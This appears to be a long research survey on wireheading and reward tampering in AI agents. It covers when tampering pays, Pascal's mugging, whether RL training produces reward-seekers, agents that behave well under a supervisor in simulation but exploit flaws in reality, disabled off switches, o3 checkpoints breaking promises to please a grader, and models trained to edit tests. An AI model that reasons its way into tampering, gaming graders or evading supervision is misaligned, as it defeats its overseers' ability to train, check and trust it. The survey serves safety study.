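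The agent that can set its reward to a million per step loses only one step's reward when an attempt fails. With a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt, its expected return is about 99,000 if it tries once and then goes back to work, and about 9 million if it tries at every step until it succeeds. Being able to try again doesn't lower the chance of success needed to make the first attempt worthwhile, because the agent faces the same choice after each failure. But if the first attempt is worthwhile, so is the next one, and the agent will keep trying.

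The attempts may not be independent. The 0.1 percent might be the agent's estimate of the chance that a fixed fact holds, such as the memory being writable. Then either every attempt would succeed or every attempt would fail, so a thousand attempts would have the same 0.1 percent chance of success as one. A sensible agent would learn from its first failure that the rest would fail too, and stop. The agent would also get no second attempt if its operators shut it down after the first failure.

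Even when an attempt to tamper is worth more than honest work, the agent may do better to wait. Suppose failure ends all reward and the chance of success today is 1 in 100,000. An attempt now is worth 1,000, ten times as much as honest work. If the chance will rise to 1 in 1,000 after 100 more steps of honest work, waiting until then is worth about 36,700 after discounting. Waiting 1,000 steps for certain success is worth only about 4,400, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the prize loses almost all its value by then.

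The threshold therefore tells us when tampering beats a lifetime of honest work, which may be long before the best moment to try.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager about belief in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you something vastly more valuable in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the wallet is worth 100 to you and the promised reward is worth 100 million, handing it over has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the stranger is honest exceeds one in a million. If you think the chance is only one in a trillion, the stranger can promise more than 100 trillion.

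Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, treats the mugging as a weakness that designers could build into AI agents by accident. Suppose an action has a bad outcome with utility U(bad), and somebody promises the agent a reward with utility U(reward) for taking it. If p is the chance that the promise is honest, then

expected utility of the action = p × U(reward) + U(bad).

However small the probability p that a promise will be kept, a large enough promised reward makes the agent's expected gain positive. The agent might then hand over money, disclose secrets or hurt someone, and the person who made the promise never has to keep it. For an agent that maximises reward, "I will set your reward to a trillion" would be such a promise.

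An agent that tampers on its own initiative, however, doesn't have to trust anyone's promise of a reward. A memory location can hold the number one million, so the size of the reward isn't in doubt, only whether the agent can access the memory. A one-in-a-million chance isn't absurdly small either, since engineers who certify aircraft routinely deal with smaller probabilities.

A worse problem is that expected utility can be infinite if utility has no upper limit. For example, a gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of a utility of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent can't use expected utility to choose between two such gambles. Heinisch cites a 2008 proof by Peter de Blanc that expected utility diverges in this way when utility is unbounded and the agent can have infinitely many different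 perceptions.

AIXI, the idealised agent in Ring and Orseau's work, avoids the problem of infinite returns because its rewards are part of its perceptions, which come from a finite set, so some reward must be the largest. A reward stored in a computer's memory also has a maximum. An actual agent would therefore need only a very small chance of success for tampering to be worthwhile, but its returns would not be infinite.

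### A mugging in reward learning

Some agents have to work out what people want by watching them, instead of receiving a ready-made reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent can see the behaviour but has to infer the reward function and the planner.

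Any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who eats cake every day might love cake and plan well, or might hate cake and plan as badly as possible. More observation can't show which is true, even if the agent can predict everything the person will do. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is about as complex as one with the opposite reward, and more complex than some silly ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The agent needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from observation.

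Armstrong used this model to construct a mugging. Suppose the agent could operate on a person's brain, so that afterwards the person behaves like somebody who is perfectly pursuing a different, much easier goal. On any reasonable assumptions, the surgery has overridden what the person wanted. But an agent that never sets a probability to zero will leave some small chance, ε, that the new behaviour is rational and the new goal is the right one to serve after surgery. Let V be the most value the agent can achieve if it leaves the person alone, and Ω the most it can achieve under the best goal it could install. Surgery is then the better plan, roughly, if

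εΩ > V.

This is the threshold formula again, with F equal to zero and ε in place of p. If V is 100 and Ω is 100 million, an ε above one in a million is enough. The surgery always works in this example, and ε is the small probability that its result counts as what the person wanted.

The maximum Ω depends on which goals the agent considers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, rewards lie between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, Ω then can't exceed 100, so if V is 5, ε has to be above 5 percent. Designers could also rescale every possible goal so that its highest achievable value is 1. But surgery changes what is achievable, so a scale fixed at the start might become unfair, and an agent that kept rescaling might keep abandoning its earlier plans.

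*Rationalising humans* then describes a mugging in which the agent keeps the person's goal as it is but makes the person better at pursuing it. This doesn't need a tiny probability or a huge reward. If people aren't perfectly rational, the agent always gains by making them so, even when the size of the reward is limited.

### Limiting the reward

The simplest reply to all these muggings is to cap utility or reward. If nothing can be worth more than 1, a promise of a trillion is worth at most 1. Caps stop some tampering for the same reason. In the fourth case in the table, the agent needs a 90 percent chance of success for tampering to be worthwhile.

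A cap on reward can even make an agent cautious. Suppose only one outcome counts, and honest work achieves it 99.9999 percent of the time. A grand plan meant to guarantee that outcome is then a bad choice if it works 99.9 percent of the time and ruins everything otherwise. Without a cap, the same plan might promise enough extra reward to justify the risk.

But a cap on rewards doesn't help if tampering is easy. Amodei and colleagues note that capping can block strategies with a low chance of success and a high payoff, but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The robot can be almost certain that this will work. Similarly, in the 2017 model of Everitt and colleagues, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot that maximises observed reward still prefers the shower where its sensor short-circuits.

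Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the true and observed rewards never differ by more than a small amount, but rejected this because in all their examples the observed reward can be high while the true reward is 0 or close to it. A cap on the observed reward doesn't limit how badly the agent can do the task. Experiments with bounded rewards have found the same weakness. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents solved a task in 2 of 80 runs when they could tamper, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't.

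The designers also have to decide where honest work should fall on the scale. If ordinary good work earns 0.9, the agent gains little by tampering, but also little by doing exceptionally well. If ordinary work earns 0.05, to leave room for a breakthrough worth 1, a 5 percent chance of success makes tampering worth as much as honest work, even if a failed attempt earns nothing. The cap must also be out of the agent's reach, because a cap written into the reward function disappears if the agent rewrites the function.

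Razdan raises further objections to bounded utility as a general rule for rational agents. Caring just as much about the next paperclip, however many already exist, is not obviously irrational, and adding a bound merely to avoid paradoxes seems arbitrary. An agent may also get around a bound if the prize includes a longer life or more computing power. Capping each step's reward but not the total has a similar problem.

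The objection that a bound on reward is arbitrary matters more to philosophers than to engineers, because a designer who chooses a reward scale isn't making a claim about what it would be rational to value. Razdan, for example, recommends a bound as an extra layer of protection.

### Ignoring very small chances

Razdan's preferred solution is for agents to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered a fixed cutoff but, in Razdan's account, rejected it as arbitrary and paradoxical. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, an agent with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would treat every ticket's chance of winning as zero and conclude that no ticket will win. The philosopher Nicholas Smith avoids this by letting the cutoff vary between decisions and keeping it no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome.

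Razdan suggests basing the cutoff on the chance that the agent's own reasoning has broken down because of faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. On this view, if such a failure is more likely than a stranger's promise being true, it better explains even apparent evidence for the promise.

That seems too strong. A given ticket may be less likely to win a big lottery than its owner is to be hallucinating, but an owner who has checked the numbers three times and received the money should believe that the ticket won. A malfunction could produce many different experiences, and few of them would look exactly like winning.

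The proposal also has trouble preventing tampering. Razdan says that in a well-designed system the chance of such a breakdown might be 1 in 10 billion or less. Every threshold in the table is well above that, so a cutoff at that level wouldn't stop any of those attempts. Designers could set a higher cutoff, but an agent that ignored a one-in-a-million chance of successful tampering would also ignore a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a realistic cutoff, and that people can assess the rest with specialised methods and different cutoffs. The first part of this reply works only if the cutoff is very low, and a cutoff that low doesn't stop the tampering.

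A cutoff may also fail when an agent can make repeated attempts. An agent with a cutoff of 1 percent would ignore a single attempt with a 0.1 percent chance of success. But it wouldn't ignore a plan to make 1,000 independent attempts, which has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The cutoff's protection therefore depends on whether the agent evaluates its actions one at a time or as part of a longer plan.

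### Doubting large promises

Another answer to the mugger is to become more sceptical as the promised reward grows. If the chance of receiving a reward of size N is never more than 1/N, the expected gain (the chance multiplied by N) can't exceed 1, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Scepticism that grows more slowly isn't enough. If the chance is 1/√N, a promise of a trillion still has an expected value of a million.

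An agent like AIXI has no such scepticism built in. It gives more weight to hypotheses that a short program can describe, and a short program can describe an enormous number, such as ten to the power of a hundred. A designer could add a separate penalty for the size of the promised reward, but the agent might then give almost no weight to a large payoff even with excellent evidence for it.

Being more sceptical of larger rewards would be a mistake in the case of tampering. Once an agent can write to the memory that holds its reward, writing a million is no harder than writing 1, so the chance of success doesn't fall as the number grows. Designers could make it fall by having the training software reject any reward outside the expected range. The agent's best choice would then be the largest number the software accepts, so the check is another way to cap the reward.

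## Does training produce agents that pursue reward itself?

The threshold formula applies to an agent that calculates the expected return of each option and chooses the highest. A trained agent might not make this calculation. Its policy comes from many small updates that respond only to what happened during training, so it may never learn to tamper, even if tampering has the highest expected return.

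### A success that almost never comes

Suppose an agent chooses between honest work and tampering at every step. Honest work gives a reward of 1. Tampering has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a reward of 1,000,000 and otherwise gives nothing, so its average reward is 100. A planner given these figures would tamper at every step.

A trial-and-error learner doesn't know these figures. It estimates the value of each action, starting at 0, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If it tries tampering on 1 percent of steps, its chance of succeeding on any given step is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, so its first success takes about a million steps on average. Until then, its estimate for tampering stays at 0 because every attempt has earned no reward. If training stops after 100,000 steps, there is a 90 percent chance that the agent has never succeeded. Its designers would then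 see an agent that tried to tamper about 1,000 times, gained nothing and learned to do its job.

The first success can produce the opposite error. After each attempt, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, sets how far each attempt moves the learner's estimate of what tampering is worth. With α at 0.1, one lucky success raises the estimate from 0 to 100,000, which is a thousand times too high. Each failure then cuts the estimate by a tenth, so after n failures in a row it is 100,000 × 0.9ⁿ. It takes 110 failures to bring that below 1, and until then the learner does little except tamper. It would do the same if the true chance of success were 1 in 10 million, even though tampering would then be worth only 0.1 and honest work would be the better choice.

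At the original success rate of 1 in 10,000, the learner has only about a 1 percent chance of succeeding again during those 110 attempts, so it usually goes back to honest work for another million steps or so. Over a long run, it spends roughly one step in 10,000 tampering, although tampering is worth a hundred times as much as honest work.

The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy excludes both errors by assuming that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (Langlois and Everitt, 2021, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*). One suitable rate is 1 divided by the number of tries so far, which makes the estimate a plain average. With that rate, if the first success came on the 10,000th attempt, the estimate would rise to exactly 100. But real training runs end after a limited number of tries.

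Reinforcement learning for language models has the same limit, because it typically strengthens the high-scoring answers among those the model produces, so it can't strengthen an answer the model never gives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward function evaluates. But a language model doesn't explore at random. Its training text covers reward functions and computer security, so the model may try a sensible way of tampering early on, whereas random exploration would take millions of steps to find one.

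### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often misdescribe what reward does. In common training algorithms, the reward sets how strongly an update reinforces the computation that led to the action. The agent doesn't have to see the reward or know that it exists.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, which was about recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, and each press would make further presses more likely. But the computations that training has strengthened are about trash, and they give the robot no reason to press the button.

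In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin, it still ran to the right, so it had ended up pursuing neither the coin nor the reward. It is hard to predict what an agent will pursue in such cases. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments. For this reason, they studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments.

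Turner's argument shows that we can't conclude an agent wants reward just because reward was used to train it. It doesn't rule out a trained agent wanting reward, and it mostly doesn't apply to agents explicitly designed to pursue reward, such as AIXI or a planner that models its own reward process. Such a planner can choose to tamper regardless of which behaviours its past rewards reinforced.

Another reply concerns the training algorithm rather than the agent. Training searches through possible policies for one with a high return. If the agent's computer is part of the world the agent acts on, some of those policies overwrite the memory that holds the reward, and no policy that leaves that memory alone can score higher. The best policy therefore tampers, and a powerful enough search should find it, even if none of the policies along the way represented reward.

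The worked example shows that "powerful enough" is a strong assumption. Most training makes small changes to the current policy, so it can settle on a policy that does honest work well without ever coming close to one that tampers. This protects the designers only while exploration stays poor, and they have a strong reason to improve it because better exploration also makes agents more useful.

An agent's understanding of its own training can also affect whether it pursues reward. If updates strengthen particular habits, as in Turner's account, an agent that cares about helping people has a reason to avoid rewards for anything else, even if that lowers its return, because a reward for tampering would turn it into an agent that tampers. If the developers instead train many agents and keep only the top scorers, an agent with the same values has a reason to collect as much reward as it can,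 since otherwise the developers will discard it.

### The value function decides

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that reward need not become an agent's goal but is not reassured by this. Byrnes was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. They suggest basing these agents' rewards on measurable quantities, such as a user's heart rate or daily steps, and adjusting how the quantities are combined according to how satisfied the user is.

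Byrnes considers agents that have both a reward function and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. An agent has to use the value function to evaluate its plans, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Training brings the value function closer to the reward, but the two can still differ on a plan unlike anything the agent has tried before. Usually, carrying out the plan corrects the difference, because the agent receives the reward and its value function is updated. If the plan is to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent the edit.

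Byrnes illustrates this with addictive drugs. The brain's reward function would give a high reward for taking them, but many people refuse to try them because they don't want to become addicts. Some people change their reward function to suit the values they already have. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

On this account, an agent might tamper without wanting more reward. It might edit its reward function so that further training can't change what it values, much as the alcoholic does. The designers would welcome that if the agent had the values they intended. Byrnes expects that it wouldn't, and that it would cooperate with people only while doing so served its own ends. The prediction is about agents that learn mostly from experience, and the essay doesn't test it on any.

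### Four learning rules under the same supervisor

Even in tiny worlds, where an algorithm can try everything, reinforcement learning doesn't always find the policy with the highest return. Langlois and Everitt showed this with what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. In the ordinary model, the action the agent chooses is the action that happens. In theirs, something can replace it, such as a supervisor who steps in or a damaged motor. They add a function

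P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is the one that happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave somewhere else before letting it act.

In one experiment, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the other one. In both, it can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Before any real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

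Langlois and Everitt trained agents 100 times with each of four learning rules. Every run of a given rule ended with the same policy. The returns below follow from the rewards just described.

| Learning rule | What the update assumes will happen next | Where the agent chooses to go | In the simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
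| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that really happened, including any override | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing, because it compares the total returns of whole policies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

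An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Three of the four rules did worse. Q-learning never learns to avoid the supervisor, because its update values each state as if there were no supervisor to stop the agent from taking its highest-valued action. Its estimates stay that way even after 10 million steps of getting caught.

Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest return, which behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the reward function's flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they get lower returns, because an agent that keeps getting caught makes the flaw obvious.

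Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In two small grid worlds adapted from an earlier test suite, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone, as designers would want, but also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. Agents trained with the other two rules avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. To get both behaviours right, designers must decide which kinds of interference the update takes into account.

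These results count against the assumption that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour, but they don't supply a learning rule that is safe from wireheading. Q-learning doesn't account for the supervisor because the supervisor replaces the agent's action. But when an agent overwrites its own reward, its chosen action is the one that happens, and the update uses the inflated reward, so with enough successes Q-learning would learn to tamper.

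### What o3 learned to want from its grader

Language models need a different kind of test. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning begins, and Byrnes reckoned in 2025 that this writing still accounted for most of their behaviour. It is unclear what reinforcement learning adds. During that stage, an automated grader scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

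Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow their grader's preferences or their users' by changing what the models believed about those preferences. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a made-up world. In one version, OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so a copy couldn't learn to favour the grader by imitation.

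The measure is

grader gap = (use of comprehensions when the grader favours them and users don't) − (use of comprehensions when users favour them and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy used comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, the gap would be 80 percentage points. A model that sided with its users would have a negative gap. The documents must give the parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials they gave only one party's preference and models guessed the others' from it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and used them.

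Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required retraining 36 copies of each checkpoint.

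The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The corresponding gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to any authority they had read about. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises.

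Another test uses honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and it can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
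|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards results therefore changed little, but telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. Some of that drop may come from reading about honesty and promises, since both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking. But both copies read about honesty, so this doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

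Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

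### Pleasing the grader and taking it over

Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward with no concept of reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about that grader. The later o3 checkpoints did this more than the earlier ones. Højmark and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anthropic's researchers on another model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model had been using the representation to earn reward.

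Meinke (2026), who supervised the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners hacked its reward, but it had no concept of reward and so could not have been seeking it. A language model might consider faking a test result, guess that a grader would catch it, and do the work properly. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well only while it expects a competent grader to check its work.

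Neither case is wireheading. A model that writes single quotes to please its grader doesn't tamper with the grader. But while the learner in the first example has to stumble on a lucky success before it tampers, a reward-seeking model can estimate what an attempt would bring without ever having made one. The threshold formula is therefore relevant to it in a way that it isn't to the boat. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may, in the extreme case, try to seize the reward process.

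Researchers have not settled how common reward-seeking is. Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they caution that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

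### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Differences between training runs might explain why models differ. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They aim to let researchers use measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such pressure may be the diversity of reinforcement learning, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

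For example, suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes, all in one environment. At first, the model succeeds through a skill specific to that environment in 10 percent of episodes, and by reasoning about what the grader will reward in 0.1 percent. Training then reinforces the specific skill about 1,000 times and reasoning about the grader about 10 times.

If the same episodes are spread over 1,000 environments that each need a different skill, training reinforces each skill about once. It still reinforces reasoning about the grader about 10 times, because every environment strengthens that same habit. Training reinforces the two equally often at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if reasoning about the grader is initially a tenth as common.

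The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same trade-off. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, it dominates by the end if training is varied enough. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. The simple count leaves out a feedback effect, in which reinforcing a habit makes it more frequent and so gives training more chances to reinforce it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this kind of feedback, which makes the model's starting habits matter more.

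A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, if it tends to occur alongside success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In a small simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Thinking about the grader could spread in the same way, merely because it tends to accompany good answers.

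But training in varied environments favours any habit that is useful across them, and many such habits are harmless. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example. Following instructions is another. When graders reward exactly that, it scores as well as reward-seeking, and variety alone doesn't favour one over the other. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders reward something the designers didn't intend, so the quality of the graders may matter as much as the number of environments.

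Such a model might also pursue things other than reward. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting flaws in the grader is allowed, may help. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so training is less likely to favour reward-seeking over the motives the developers intended.

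## What do simulations in small worlds show?

In a small simulated world, experimenters can skip the question of what training produces. They write an agent that pursues reward, give it a way to tamper, and observe what it does. Four studies from 2016 to 2019 did roughly this, three in mazes of square tiles and one in the game Snake. In all four, the tempting option gave reward every time an agent took it, so the studies show what agents do when the gain is certain. Only the Snake study varied the size of that reward.

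### A tile that pays 10¹⁶

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser. In one, the agent can wirehead. This agent is a simplified version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. Ring and Orseau also used AIXI.

The AIXIjs agent moves through a maze, ten tiles by ten in the standard version, where one tile hides a reward dispenser. The agent knows the layout but not which tile has the dispenser, so it keeps only one hypothesis for each possible position and updates their probabilities as it explores. To choose a move, it samples imagined futures (600 by default) and looks six steps ahead.

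Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe the same kind of maze in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The agent receives −1 for crossing an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 from the dispenser with a fixed probability, which is 0.75 in the standard maze. An agent that has found the dispenser therefore receives 75 per step on average.

For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. Stepping on it alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. At first the agent looks for the dispenser as usual. Once the blue tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight to the tile, and afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful.

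The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model of the maze must already have included the tile and its effect. With that model, the result follows almost automatically. Aslanides presents it as an illustration, since wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser. The reward didn't need to be enormous, because a tile that set every reward to 80 would also have beaten the dispenser.

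A reward of 10¹⁶ per step had no effect on the agent from seven steps away, because its plans ended before they reached the tile. A short planning horizon can therefore protect against even an enormous reward, but only until the agent gets close, and in this simulation ordinary exploration brought it close enough.

Another AIXIjs experiment, unrelated to tampering, shows a practical problem with very large payoffs. One agent seeks surprising observations instead of reward. It scores each observation by the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that observation, so the score has no upper limit. The planner has to divide its estimates by the largest possible score to put them on a common scale, so Aslanides had to make up a maximum of 1,000, which is the score for an observation with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

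If the made-up maximum is too low, Aslanides explains, the agent chases "vanishing probabilities". If it is too high, all plans look almost equally worthless and the search has little to guide it. A similar agent with a bounded score did better. Rewards of 10¹⁶ could cause the same problem as a maximum that is too high. On that scale, the dispenser's 100 is one part in 100 trillion, so a planner could hardly tell a good honest plan from a bad one.

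### Agents that can reach their own parts

AIXI acts on its world from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. A robot's program, by contrast, runs on a computer in the same world the robot acts on. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies agents between these two cases, whose actions can change some of their own parts.

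They extended AIXIjs with new versions of the blue tile, which made four in all:

- One replaces the reward signal with the maximum number, as in the original demonstration.
- One rewrites the reward function so that every state of the world earns the maximum.
- One replaces the agent's observations, so that it seems to have a dispenser that always pays wherever it goes.
- One rewrites the process that produces observations, so that every tile looks like such a dispenser.

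The two observation tiles implement something similar to the delusion box. An agent has an incentive to use them only if its reward is calculated from what it observes. Majha and colleagues also consider agents whose reward depends on their beliefs about the world, which is close to what Hibbard proposed as a remedy. Such an agent might edit the memory that holds its beliefs or rewrite the routine that updates them. Majha and colleagues analysed these two cases only on paper.

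In mazes from 7 to 20 tiles on a side, the simulated agents used the tiles, but they sometimes missed the opportunity because their computing power was limited. Majha and colleagues report that the agents wireheaded consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. This agrees with the original demonstration, but the researchers don't give success rates, say how long the horizon had to be, or compare larger and smaller payoffs.

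The paper's more lasting contribution is a definition that looks only at behaviour. It compares an agent that can reach its own parts with one whose actions affect only the outside world. Write Π_P(q) for the first agent's set of policies in an environment q, and Π_D(q) for the second's. The first agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

Π_P(q) ≠ Π_D(q)

in every environment where neither set already includes all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common, which means that it always wireheads. For a cleaning robot, the test is whether it would behave differently if it lost the ability to edit its own memory.

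An advantage of the definition is that nobody needs to find the reward inside the agent. But it counts every difference in behaviour, including harmless ones. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might improve how it observes the world, and that this could be desirable. The definition also treats an agent that would tamper for a small gain the same as one that would tamper only for a gain of 10¹⁶. Because the condition must hold in every such environment, an agent that tampers in all but one of them isn't formally vulnerable.

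Theorists still don't agree on how to model agents that are fully part of their world. In the most extreme model that Wyeth and Hutter review, the agent is a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. They doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They prefer a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself, but that version still needs unlimited computing power. This helps explain why experimenters place tamper tiles by hand, deciding in advance which of the agent's own parts it can reach.

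### Which rewards can an agent trust?

In the 2017 model by Everitt and colleagues, a corruption function turns true rewards into observed ones. The agent doesn't need to know where it can tamper. It sees only the observed rewards and has to decide which to believe. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start which rewards were corrupt.

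The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption can each follow any pattern, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest worst-case regret any agent could have. To do much better, any learning method needs some assumption about the corruption.

The proof pairs each possible world with a second one. Wherever the true reward is r in the first world, it is 1 − r in the second, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. For example, the robot that gets a high reward in the shower might also get one from baking cakes. From the rewards alone, it can't tell which of the two is false.

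Assuming that only a few states are corrupt doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues built worlds where at most two states are corrupt and many are good, yet an agent that maximises observed reward still settles in a corrupt one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

An agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it can do just as badly. It learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it cannot independently check a reward that looks too good.

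### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues' remedy in this setting is the quantiliser, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser chooses at random among all the options that are good enough, instead of choosing the one with the highest observed reward. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

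Suppose a world has |S| states, at most q of them corrupt, and good states are common. With the best choice of δ, the agent's regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, that is about 0.06. A maximiser's regret could still be close to 1, because the corrupt state may be the one that looks best.

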